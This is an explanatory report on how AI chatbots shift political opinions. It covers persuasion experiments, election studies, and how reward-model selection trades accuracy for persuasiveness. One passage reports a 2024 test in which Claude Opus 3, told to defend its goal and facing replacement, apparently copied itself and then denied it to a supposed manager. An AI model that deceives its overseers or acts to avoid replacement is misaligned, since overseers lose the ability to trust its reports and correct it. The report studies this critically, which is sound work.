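# Political Persuasion by AI Systems: How It Works, What It Risks, and Whether Persona-Based Systems Are Safer

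## What political persuasion by AI is and how it is measured

Political persuasion by AI happens when artificial intelligence systems change people's political opinions. These systems are mainly chatbots, which hold written conversations with their users. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to generate replies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, in which language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. On average, participants' opinions moved towards the position the model argued for.

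That finding raises two questions. The first is why a system that its makers optimise for political persuasion might be dangerous. The second is whether a different kind of system would be safer. That system would speak as a persona (a character with its own manner, beliefs and values) drawn from historical figures, and would have gone through less reinforcement learning (training that makes a model's high-scoring replies more likely). Both answers depend on where persuasion turns into manipulation and on what a "10-point effect" in an experiment means.

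### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as influence over a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist, which separates it from coercion. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias. Deception is the kind of manipulation that plants false beliefs.

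Many philosophers add that a manipulator must act intentionally and covertly. El-Sayed and colleagues drop both conditions. They define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to convince, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Researchers can therefore classify an output without settling whether a language model intends anything, but they have to judge the output's likely effects, and people will dispute those judgements.

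Three cases, all about a vote on rent control, show where the disputes arise.

Suppose a chatbot gives true figures on how much tenants would save under rent control but leaves out studies that found fewer flats to let afterwards. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the techniques that alter a person's choice environment, a group they rate as an intermediate risk because every speaker has to select something. If the user knows that the chatbot is an advocate, this is ordinary persuasion, because they can discount what it says and look for the other side. Presenting the same list as a neutral summary of the evidence is manipulation, because it leads the user to believe, falsely, that all the evidence points one way.

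If a human canvasser gives a false figure, most people would call her deceptive only if she knew it was false, and mistaken if she believed it. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to give a false figure in good faith. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a definition that avoids this problem by treating deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Under this definition, a chatbot that tends to produce wrong figures because they win people over is deceptive regardless of what goes on inside the model, while an isolated wrong figure is an error.

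In the last case, the chatbot writes that someone as thoughtful as the user will surely see why the cap is right, but gives no reason. Flattery can make a listener more receptive to a good argument, but here the user has no argument to assess. Any change of mind therefore bypasses their reasoning, which makes the message manipulative even without a false claim about rents. Appealing to emotion is not manipulative in itself. A description of a family losing its home also appeals to feeling, but that feeling is relevant to the policy, unlike the user's thoughtfulness.

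Real conversations mix these elements, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also finds that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Persuasion can cause outcome harm, which comes from what people believe or do after being persuaded, and process harm, which comes from how they were persuaded. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm, as when good arguments convince someone to serve a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. Manipulation causes process harm because it damages a person's autonomy, even when things turn out well. For example, a scare story does only process harm if it pushes a voter towards the candidate she would have chosen anyway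 after careful thought.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process, partly because people agree more readily about which methods are bad than about which results are bad. This reason is stronger in politics, where voters disagree about whether a result such as rent control is bad. But a test of process alone would miss the harm that one operator might do to a democracy by persuading millions of people in the same direction, honestly and without manipulation.

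### How a chatbot is made

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. If given the opening of a party conference speech, it continues the speech in the voice of whichever party the opening suggests.

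Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives scores for them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A program can score a response to a mathematics problem by checking the answer, but a political conversation has no correct answer to check against. The score has to come from people's reactions or from a reward model, which is a separate model that predicts the score a response would get.

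The developer chooses what the score measures, such as how helpful people find a reply or how far it would move their opinion. A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning, to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate replies (best-of-k selection). Hackenburg and colleagues used theirs this way in 2025.

After a model is trained, its operator (the company or campaign that runs the chatbot) can still instruct it through a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's first message. The prompt can set a task, a tone or a persona. Commercial assistants already have a persona of sorts, a polite and knowledgeable helper. A historical persona is modelled on a real person from the past.

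The proposal for safer systems therefore combines three choices that developers can make separately. An operator can use a one-paragraph system prompt to give an Abraham Lincoln persona to a model that has had a great deal of reinforcement learning. A developer can also cut the reinforcement learning and keep the ordinary assistant character. We can infer little about the other two changes from evidence that one of them makes a system safer.

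### Four situations

"AI persuasion" covers four situations, and they differ in who chose the aim.

A campaign can instruct a model to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) took this approach, using system prompts to make frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, argue using facts. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. When a model is instructed this way, the company that built it does not choose the aim and may not know of it.

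A developer can train a model to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. They also trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a participant's mind. Someone who read only such a chatbot's system prompt could miss much of what makes it persuasive.

AI assistants can change users' political views without being instructed to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six widely used models, none of which was told to persuade, while the rest chatted about travel. Of those who discussed US political issues, 44% said that the conversation had changed their views, and individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale. That average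 counts movement in either direction and does not subtract the movement in the travel group, so it overstates the conversations' effect. The overall shifts were still larger than those in the travel group, but modest compared with the effects of models instructed to persuade.

To assess whether this influence was harmful, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after reading balanced briefings, questioning competing experts and discussing the issues in small groups. Across 65 proposals, the chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers point out that two processes can lead to similar opinions in different ways. Unlike the chatbot conversations, the polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

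Lastly, a model might pursue influence for an aim of its own. It may most need to persuade its overseers, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a model with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit it. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an exchange from a 2024 test in which researchers told the model Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then let it find messages suggesting that a new model would replace it. When a supposed manager asked how a copy of the model had reached another server, it claimed not to know and to be unable to copy itself. The test is evidence that a model can mislead its overseers to serve a goal. It is much weaker evidence that a model would form such a goal unprompted, because the researchers had supplied both the goal and the order to defend it.

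### The standard experiment

Both sets of experiments by Hackenburg's teams follow the same plan. A participant reads a political statement and rates their agreement from 0 to 100, usually on three similar items that the researchers average. Software then assigns the participant at random either to a conversation with a model that argues for the statement or to a control group. Conversations run for two to ten turns; in the 2025 experiments they averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards the participant rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

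persuasive effect = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group

The answer is in percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them reflects the conversation. The control group's ratings show how much opinions shift for other reasons, such as second thoughts on seeing the question again. Researchers use the first rating mainly to make the estimate more precise, by adjusting for differences that existed before the conversation.

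Control groups vary between studies. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, control participants chatted with a model about a neutral topic, so the comparison excludes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot. This precaution mattered even more for Hewitt and colleagues, because half of their topics were about chatbots.

The design has weak points. If people who dislike the argument quit halfway, those who remain will look more persuadable than the public is. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis counting every dropout as unpersuaded, and the main results held. Participants might also give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that part of the effect was still detectable five to ten months later, which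 is hard to explain as politeness. Neither check addresses the artificial setting, in which people are paid to have a political conversation they might never have started themselves.

In an invented example, two groups rate the statement "The city should cap rents", and each averages 43 at the start. The control group ends at 45 and the persuasion group at 55. The persuasion group rose by 12 points, but 2 of those would have happened anyway, so the persuasive effect is 55 − 45 = 10 pp.

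Relative figures also need careful reading. In the 2025 experiments, models prompted to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, a difference of 2.3 points (10.6 against 8.3).

### Opinion points and votes

A 10 percentage point (pp) effect is a change in an average rating. The unit makes it easy to misread as ten extra voters in every hundred, but the same change in the average can produce very different voting results.

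Suppose the control group's final average of 45 comes from 40% of people at a rating of 20, 20% at 45 and 40% at 70. Suppose also that everyone above 50 would vote for the rent cap. The table shows three ways a persuasion group's average could end up 10 points higher.

| Who moves | Average rating | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 45 | 40% |
| Everyone, by 10 points | 55 | 60% |
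| Only the firm opponents, from 20 to 45 | 55 | 40% |
| Only the existing supporters, from 70 to 95 | 55 | 40% |

An experimenter would report an average shift of 10 pp for each of the last three rows, but the yes vote rises by 20 points in one of them and does not change in the other two. The vote depends on how many people switch between no and yes, and the average does not show this.

Some researchers count how many people switch sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who initially opposed a statement supported it after talking to an AI. This measure is closer to a vote than an average is, but it covers only initial opponents and doesn't subtract people who would have switched anyway.

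A change in attitude towards a policy is also easier to link to a vote in a referendum on that policy than in an election for office. A voter who has become more favourable to rent control may still dislike the candidate who promises it, or may not vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Their own behavioural test measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity, and they leave the study of choices between candidates to future research.

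The effect on an election also depends on reach, or how many voters the AI talks to. Suppose a million people vote, 50,000 of them finish a conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and 4% of those switch from one candidate to the other. Those 2,000 votes are 0.2% of the total, and switching them moves the gap between the two candidates by 0.4 points. That would decide a very close race but wouldn't change the result of most others.

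## How far a chatbot conversation moves voters

The experiments by Hackenburg's teams measured opinions about policies, but in most elections people choose between candidates, whom they may already know well and feel strongly about. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could change people's preferences between candidates during real campaigns. In August and September 2024, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 Canadians (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and 2,118 Poles (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki).

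### The effect in three elections

American participants first rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), said how likely they were to vote, and named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. They then discussed that topic with the model for three rounds, about eight minutes in all. The researchers told the model to be respectful and fact-based while trying to win support for its candidate. They also told it to make that candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the opponent's supporters less likely.

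These experiments had no control group. Some participants talked to a model arguing for one candidate and the rest to a model arguing for the other, and the main result is the gap between the two groups' ratings afterwards. A 10-point gap is a weaker result than a 10-point persuasive effect, because two models that each move people 5 points in opposite directions can produce it.

| Election | Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in intended votes |
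|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The last column shows how many more people in every hundred said they would vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's advocate rather than to the opponent's. The Canadian and Polish results are for the standard version of the chatbot, which 766 Canadians and 523 Poles used. The estimates are rough, especially in Poland, where the 95% confidence interval for the preference gap runs from 6.7 to 13.2 points.

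Before-and-after ratings confirm that each model accounted for about half of the gap between the groups. Canadians moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking to the pro-Carney model and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after talking to the pro-Poilievre model. In Poland the shift was about 5.2 points in each direction. If the American gap of 2.9 points also split evenly, each model there moved people by about 1.5 points.

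The American effect may be smaller because people had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a chatbot had little to add. Lin and colleagues suggest this in the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. They also suggest that a two-party contest might leave less room for preferences to shift, and that the American model may have been less persuasive because it praised a candidate to voters who opposed that candidate while discouraging them from voting. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the three countries differed in all of these ways at once.

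In the US, conversations about policy produced a gap of roughly 3.8 points, about twice the gap from conversations about the candidates' personal qualities.

### Opponents, supporters and turnout

The models changed preferences mainly among people who had favoured the other candidate, partly because most supporters had started at or near the end of the preference scale and had little room to move further. But some opponents also changed their intended votes. In Canada and Poland, about 10 in 100 people who had not supported the model's candidate switched to that candidate, compared with about 2 in 100 in the US. In the US, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between opponents and supporters.

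Among Americans who already supported the model's candidate, the conversation mostly affected their intention to vote. Trump supporters rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Trump model, and Harris supporters 2.4 points more likely after talking to the pro-Harris one. Attempts to discourage opponents from voting failed, and if anything their stated likelihood of voting rose slightly. This is reassuring about the use of chatbots to suppress turnout, but the researchers had told the model to stay positive and respectful, and a campaign trying to keep people from voting might not give that instruction.

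The effect on supporters' turnout did not replicate consistently elsewhere. The standard chatbot had no significant overall effect in Canada. In Poland, it raised the stated likelihood of voting among Trzaskowski's supporters but not among Nawrocki's.

In exploratory analyses in Canada and Poland, people who trusted AI more shifted further, while politically involved people shifted less, though the models still moved them. A chatbot that voters choose to open would probably attract disproportionately many people who trust AI.

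### A ballot measure on psychedelics

If prior knowledge limits persuasion, people should be easier to persuade on a less familiar question. In the week before the November 2024 election, the team tested this with 501 people, using a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. The team randomly assigned the 99 strong opponents and 209 strong supporters to either a control group or a model that argued against their view. The remaining 193 talked to a model that argued for one side or the other.

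Compared with their control groups, strong opponents who talked to the model ended up 14.8 points more favourable to the measure, and strong supporters ended up 5.6 points less favourable. Among everyone else, people who talked to opposing models ended up 22.7 points apart, almost eight times the gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups.

Because there were so few strong opponents, the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. The apparent difference between opponents and supporters was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the researchers removed a sentence that had speculated about it. The much larger overall effect fits the idea that people are easier to persuade when a question is unfamiliar, or when it isn't closely tied to either party.

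### What remained after a month

The researchers contacted the Americans again an average of 41 days later, and 1,936 of them (84%) answered. About a third (34%) of the original change in candidate preference seemed to have lasted, based on comparing each person's immediate change with how far they still were from their starting position at the follow-up. If everyone who didn't answer had gone back to their original view, the figure would be 25%.

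This method counts every change during the eight minutes, including any caused by the survey making participants think about the election. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids that problem. In that comparison, 26% of the original gap in preference remained, but the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

Lin and colleagues reply that their preregistered method is better at detecting an effect that has shrunk, and their simulations support this. Still, random assignment protects only the direct comparison, which gives mixed results. The share intending to vote for Harris was still 3.0 points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris model, but the difference in intended votes for Trump had disappeared. It is reasonable to think some of the effect lasted, but the estimate of a third is uncertain.

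### Removing facts and evidence

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some versions of the model to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoned argument. If people respond mainly to warmth or a good story, this should have barely reduced the model's persuasiveness.

Banning the models from using facts made them much less persuasive. In Canada the gap in candidate preference shrank by 5.9 points (59%), from 10.0 to 4.2. In Poland it shrank by 7.7 points (78%), from 9.9 to 2.2. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki model did not significantly change preferences overall, and it moved Nawrocki's supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

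One referee objected that the prompt was confusing because it told the model to discuss a candidate's qualifications without any specific facts about them, and also banned rationality and critical thinking. In one of the sample replies published in response, the model compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water and then to a skilled gardener tending the economy. The text is coherent and argues for Carney, but it contains no claims that a reader could check.

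The samples show that the model could follow the instruction, but it also did much less to answer likely objections or prompt people to think an argument through. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of losing facts and reasoning, so the drop can't be attributed to missing facts alone. The result is still consistent with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models prompted to supply facts persuaded people more.

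Two other changes in Poland made less difference. One version used broadly appealing arguments instead of tailoring them to each person, and another received no advice on how to persuade. Neither was significantly less persuasive than the standard version, though the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6 points without tailoring. The version without advice used almost the same strategies as the standard one, so a campaign would not need an expertly written prompt to get a polite chatbot that argues with facts.

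The choice of model also seems to have mattered little. The Canadians talked to a GPT, DeepSeek or Llama model, and the Poles to a GPT or DeepSeek model. Lin and colleagues found no significant differences in how persuasive the models were within either country.

### Accuracy on the left and the right

An argument based on factual claims is rational persuasion, as El-Sayed and colleagues use the term, only if those claims are sound. To check accuracy, the researchers had a separate AI model with internet access rate the chatbots' messages from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

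Models arguing for the right-leaning candidate scored lower on accuracy in all three countries. The difference was 22.5 points in the US, 6.3 in Poland and 4.7 in Canada, where the average includes the version barred from using facts. But in the psychedelics experiment, messages on both sides were about equally accurate, with a median score of 90.

To test whether the checker was biased against Trump, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with each verdict. In a separate test on news articles, the checker's ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers well.

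A low score did not always mean a false claim. The checker gave 25 to a message that wrongly said Harris supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped by 2024. It gave the same score to a message that credited Trump's tax reforms with economic growth, partly because the message left out that the growth had begun under Barack Obama, which is closer to cherry-picking. A message praising Harris's transparency scored 0, with the explanation that it was subjective and heavily biased. The scores therefore combine falsehood with slant, so the American difference of 22.5 points does not measure how many more false statements the pro-Trump model made.

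The imbalance also appeared in other models. The researchers gave the opening messages of 400 American participants to twelve other models, including ones from Google, Meta and xAI, and checked the accuracy of their first replies. Pro-Trump replies scored 49 points lower on average. The original chatbot had been least accurate in its first replies, so this figure probably overstates the difference across a whole conversation. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

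Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai of the University of Amsterdam, who refereed the paper, offer an explanation in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Nature Asia (2025) quotes them as saying that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", spreading uneven inaccuracies even when models are told to be truthful. On this account, a model that has learned less reliable material in favour of one candidate will make more mistakes when it argues for that candidate. Models from different developers gave similar results, which fits this explanation, but the experiments did not examine or change what the models had learned.

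Less accurate models were not more persuasive. The pro-Trump model, which was less accurate, was no more effective than the pro-Harris one, and Lin and colleagues found no link between accuracy and persuasiveness. But they did not randomly vary accuracy, so deliberate lies might still persuade people.

### Whether the results would hold in a real campaign

Participants had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to talk to an AI. One referee argued that such people may be unusually open to its arguments, and that distraction or cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign. The authors largely agreed, and added that campaigns would struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot at all, particularly the opposing side's supporters, who had responded most to its arguments.

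What people knew about the chatbot matters too. Nature Asia writes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the methods text quoted in the peer-review file, the researchers told the Americans that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". As in the rent-control example, calling the AI neutral makes one-sided argument manipulative. People who know that a campaign runs the chatbot might discount what it tells them, and we can't tell from the American result by how much.

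The same referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points would affect an election in which voters hear many competing messages. Lin and colleagues pointed out that intended votes changed about as much as ratings did. They also conceded that their effects were not much larger than those of traditional political advertisements, especially in the US. Advertisements also reach people who never asked to see them, so a chatbot with a slightly larger effect on each person could still change fewer votes.

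Finally, the researchers never observed anyone voting, for an ethical reason. They explained the experiment to participants before election day so that it would not affect the result. Every figure for votes and turnout therefore records what people said they would do. That is a serious gap if effects on attitudes are as poor a guide to behaviour in elections as they were in the work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

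## What optimising a model for persuasion does to it

In the election experiments, ordinary chatbots with short prompts moved some voters. Those experiments did not show how much further a model can move people when its makers set out to make it persuasive, or what else about the model changes. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They tested 19 models, varied the models' size, training and instructions, and checked 466,769 factual claims from the resulting conversations.

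The total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they joined. There were 42,357 different people, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants were randomly assigned within each experiment, so the overlap shouldn't bias the comparisons.

### What made the chatbots more persuasive

The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect. "Open models" are models that anyone can download and retrain.

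| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A prompt to argue with facts instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
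| Choosing open models' replies with a reward model | 2.32 |
| Choosing frontier models' replies with a reward model | 0.63 |

The advantage of conversation may not last. Straight after the experiment, people who had talked to GPT-4o were 8.8 points above the control group, and people who had only read its message were 6.1 points above. A month later the figures were 3.2 and 3.0. Most of the added effect of conversation had disappeared, though the estimates are too rough to rule out some remaining difference. A campaign would therefore gain more from conversations just before a vote than a month earlier.

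To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The smallest model moved opinion by about 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own undisclosed ways, the link between size and persuasiveness was too weak to distinguish from zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 used roughly 5 and 12 times as much computing power in pretraining as GPT-4o.

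The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the 3.50-point difference between them most likely comes from post-training. That difference is larger than the 3.19 points the researchers project for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The experiment provides no evidence that OpenAI updated the model to make it more politically persuasive. An update meant to improve a general assistant may also make it more persuasive.

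The researchers also compared eight prompts. The most persuasive one told the model to argue with facts and evidence. A prompt that described all the strategies and let the model choose came second, 1.37 points better than a basic prompt that only told the model to be persuasive. One modelled on parliamentary debate came third, 1.26 points better than the basic prompt. Storytelling made no difference. Two techniques that political scientists have studied in human campaigners did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own moral values, did 0.78 points worse, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, did 1.53 points worse. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these techniques may suit people better than machines, for instance because listeners find an AI less empathic.

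Personalisation had a small effect in every form. In one version, the prompt included the participant's opening rating and their written explanation of it. In others, the training data or the reward model also used nine details such as age, party and trust in AI. None of these methods added more than one point. This somewhat eases the fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting detailed personal profiles. It also agrees with the Polish election experiment, where a version that did not tailor its arguments was not significantly less persuasive. But the comparison measures only the value of information the model receives in advance. A chatbot without a profile can still respond to what people tell it during a conversation.

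### How persuasion training works

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods of training for persuasion, separately and together, on a small and a large version of the open model Llama 3.1.

One method was imitation: supervised fine-tuning on the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

The other method selected replies with a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned to predict how persuasive a conversation would be from the messages so far. Each time a participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant received only the one that the reward model scored highest.

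This method selects among a model's replies and does not train the model with reinforcement learning, so participants saw only replies the model could already have produced. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning would do.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Small model (pp) | Large model (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversational training | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| With imitation | 6.7 | 7.8 |
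| With reward-model selection | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| With both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Selection raised the small model's effect by 51%, the study's largest gain from post-training. This made the model, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation without a frontier model could therefore run a similarly persuasive one, although it would first need data from tens of thousands of conversations, including measurements of how much each person's opinion changed.

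Imitation did not make the models detectably more persuasive. One possible reason is that some participants changed their opinions a lot because they were easy to persuade, and copying the persuader's side of those conversations would teach a model little. Imitation did raise the share of the Llama models' claims that were accurate, by 4.89 percentage points. The models may have picked up some of GPT-4o's habits, since GPT-4o conducted most of the conversations in the first experiment and its claims there were more accurate than Llama's.

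But selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, even though the reward model's only task was to predict persuasion.

### Why picking the best reply changes other traits

Selecting answers for one trait also changes their other traits. Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that a rent cap would only drive landlords away, and the chatbot drafts 12 answers and sends the one that a reward model scores highest. If the scores for such answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a randomly chosen draft scores 50 on average. The best of 12 scores about 1.63 standard deviations higher on average, so the tenant receives an answer that scores about 66.

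Now take the number of factual claims in each draft. Say the drafts contain 2 claims on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that drafts with more claims tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.3. If the relationship is linear, the expected number of claims in the chosen answer is

average + correlation × 1.63 × standard deviation = 2 + 0.3 × 1.63 × 1 ≈ 2.5

The same formula applies to any other trait that correlates with the score, including traits nobody wants. Suppose invented statistics persuade no one but appear more often in drafts full of figures. If those drafts score well, the tenant will see more invented statistics.

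The formula also shows why selection has limits. The best of 20 drafts is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the average and the best of 100 only 2.51, so each additional draft adds less. If the drafts are nearly identical, their standard deviation is small and choosing between them changes little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is why selection raised the persuasiveness of frontier models by only 0.63 points, since their developers may have trained them to answer more consistently. Selection had no significant effect on those models' accuracy either.

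### Claim density

The changes that made models more persuasive usually also led them to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87).

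Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among the models that companies had post-trained. Reward-model selection fits the pattern too. It added 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models, where it clearly increased persuasion, but only about 0.3 in the third experiment's frontier models, where it increased persuasion less. Using participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of the claim count gave similar results.

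Claim density is only part of the explanation. One of the eight prompts told the model to argue that other people, especially people like the participant, already agreed with the position. In the third experiment this prompt produced about 12 claims per conversation, almost three times as many as the basic prompt, yet it was 0.9 points less persuasive. Presumably the content of the claims matters too, because a policy's popularity may not give people a reason to support it the way facts about the policy itself do.

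Adding more claims also seems to bring diminishing returns. In a part of the first experiment that used only GPT-4o, the prompt to argue with facts added 6.4 claims and 2.65 points compared with the basic prompt, or about 0.4 points per claim. In the third experiment, where the models were newer and wordier, the same prompt added 17.5 claims and 2.8 points, or about 0.16 points per claim.

The researchers randomly assigned prompts and models, but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for facts may also produce better-organised arguments or make the model sound more expert, and the experiments can't fully separate these effects. Still, the Canadian and Polish election experiments also suggest that facts matter, since banning facts and evidence there removed more than half of the persuasive effect. If persuasion depends on producing facts, an AI has an obvious advantage over a person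 because it can produce them almost instantly, so it is informative to limit the AI's speed when comparing the two.

### The cost in accuracy

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and they counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. By this fairly lenient standard, 81% of claims were accurate.

The most persuasive combinations were less accurate. When the prompt asked for facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, about 62% of them accurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. Asking for facts therefore raised the number of accurate claims from at most 8 to roughly 16, but it raised the number of inaccurate ones by a larger factor, from about 2 to more than 9. The update to GPT-4o that added 3.50 points of persuasion also lowered the share of accurate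 claims by 12.5 points.

A large loss of accuracy can come with only a small gain in persuasion. The prompt to argue with facts made the August 2024 version of GPT-4o add 8 claims per conversation, lowered its accuracy by 5 points and made it 1.9 points more persuasive. The same prompt made Grok-3 add 22 claims and lowered its accuracy by 28 points, but its gain in persuasion was about 2.8 points, not significantly more than GPT-4o's.

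Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone used every method at once, without building such a system. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation would be most persuasive, then looked at the 500 real conversations it ranked highest. To avoid choosing conversations merely because they had turned out well, they made each prediction with a version of the statistical model trained without that conversation's result.

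| | Average conversation | 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and about seven in a highly persuasive one.

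Persuasiveness and accuracy can also rise together. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, and the share of accurate claims rose by about 5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. The trade-off appears when developers or operators push a given model to make more claims. This is probably because a model can reliably reproduce only a limited number of facts on a topic such as British rail fares. It can give five accurate facts, but if asked for 25 it starts to make some up. If this explanation is right, models with broader knowledge or access to a search engine should lose less accuracy. The models in the study date from May 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not apply to newer systems.

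### Whether the false claims do the persuading

The drop in accuracy has two possible explanations. False claims might persuade people because a model can make them as striking as necessary. Or they might be a by-product of producing many claims quickly, in which case a developer could correct them without making the system less persuasive.

To test whether lying makes a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the standard prompt to argue with facts. The fabricating version was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that lying doesn't help, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 points. A model that lied fluently and often might have been more persuasive, or people might have noticed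 its lies more often.

A second analysis compared all the experimental conditions and found that, after controlling for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion in any of the experiments. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, compared with about 0.01 points for an inaccurate claim. These are correlations between conditions, and inaccurate models may have been less persuasive for other reasons, such as clumsy writing. But the results are consistent with the election experiments, in which the less accurate pro-Trump model was no more effective than the pro-Harris one.

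A listener who remembers seven false claims has been misled, even if the falsehoods are only a by-product. But producing falsehoods as a by-product fits less well with the definition of deception that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, because the falsehoods do not seem to help the system persuade. This behaviour may be closer to human carelessness than to human deception.

### Training models to win simulated votes

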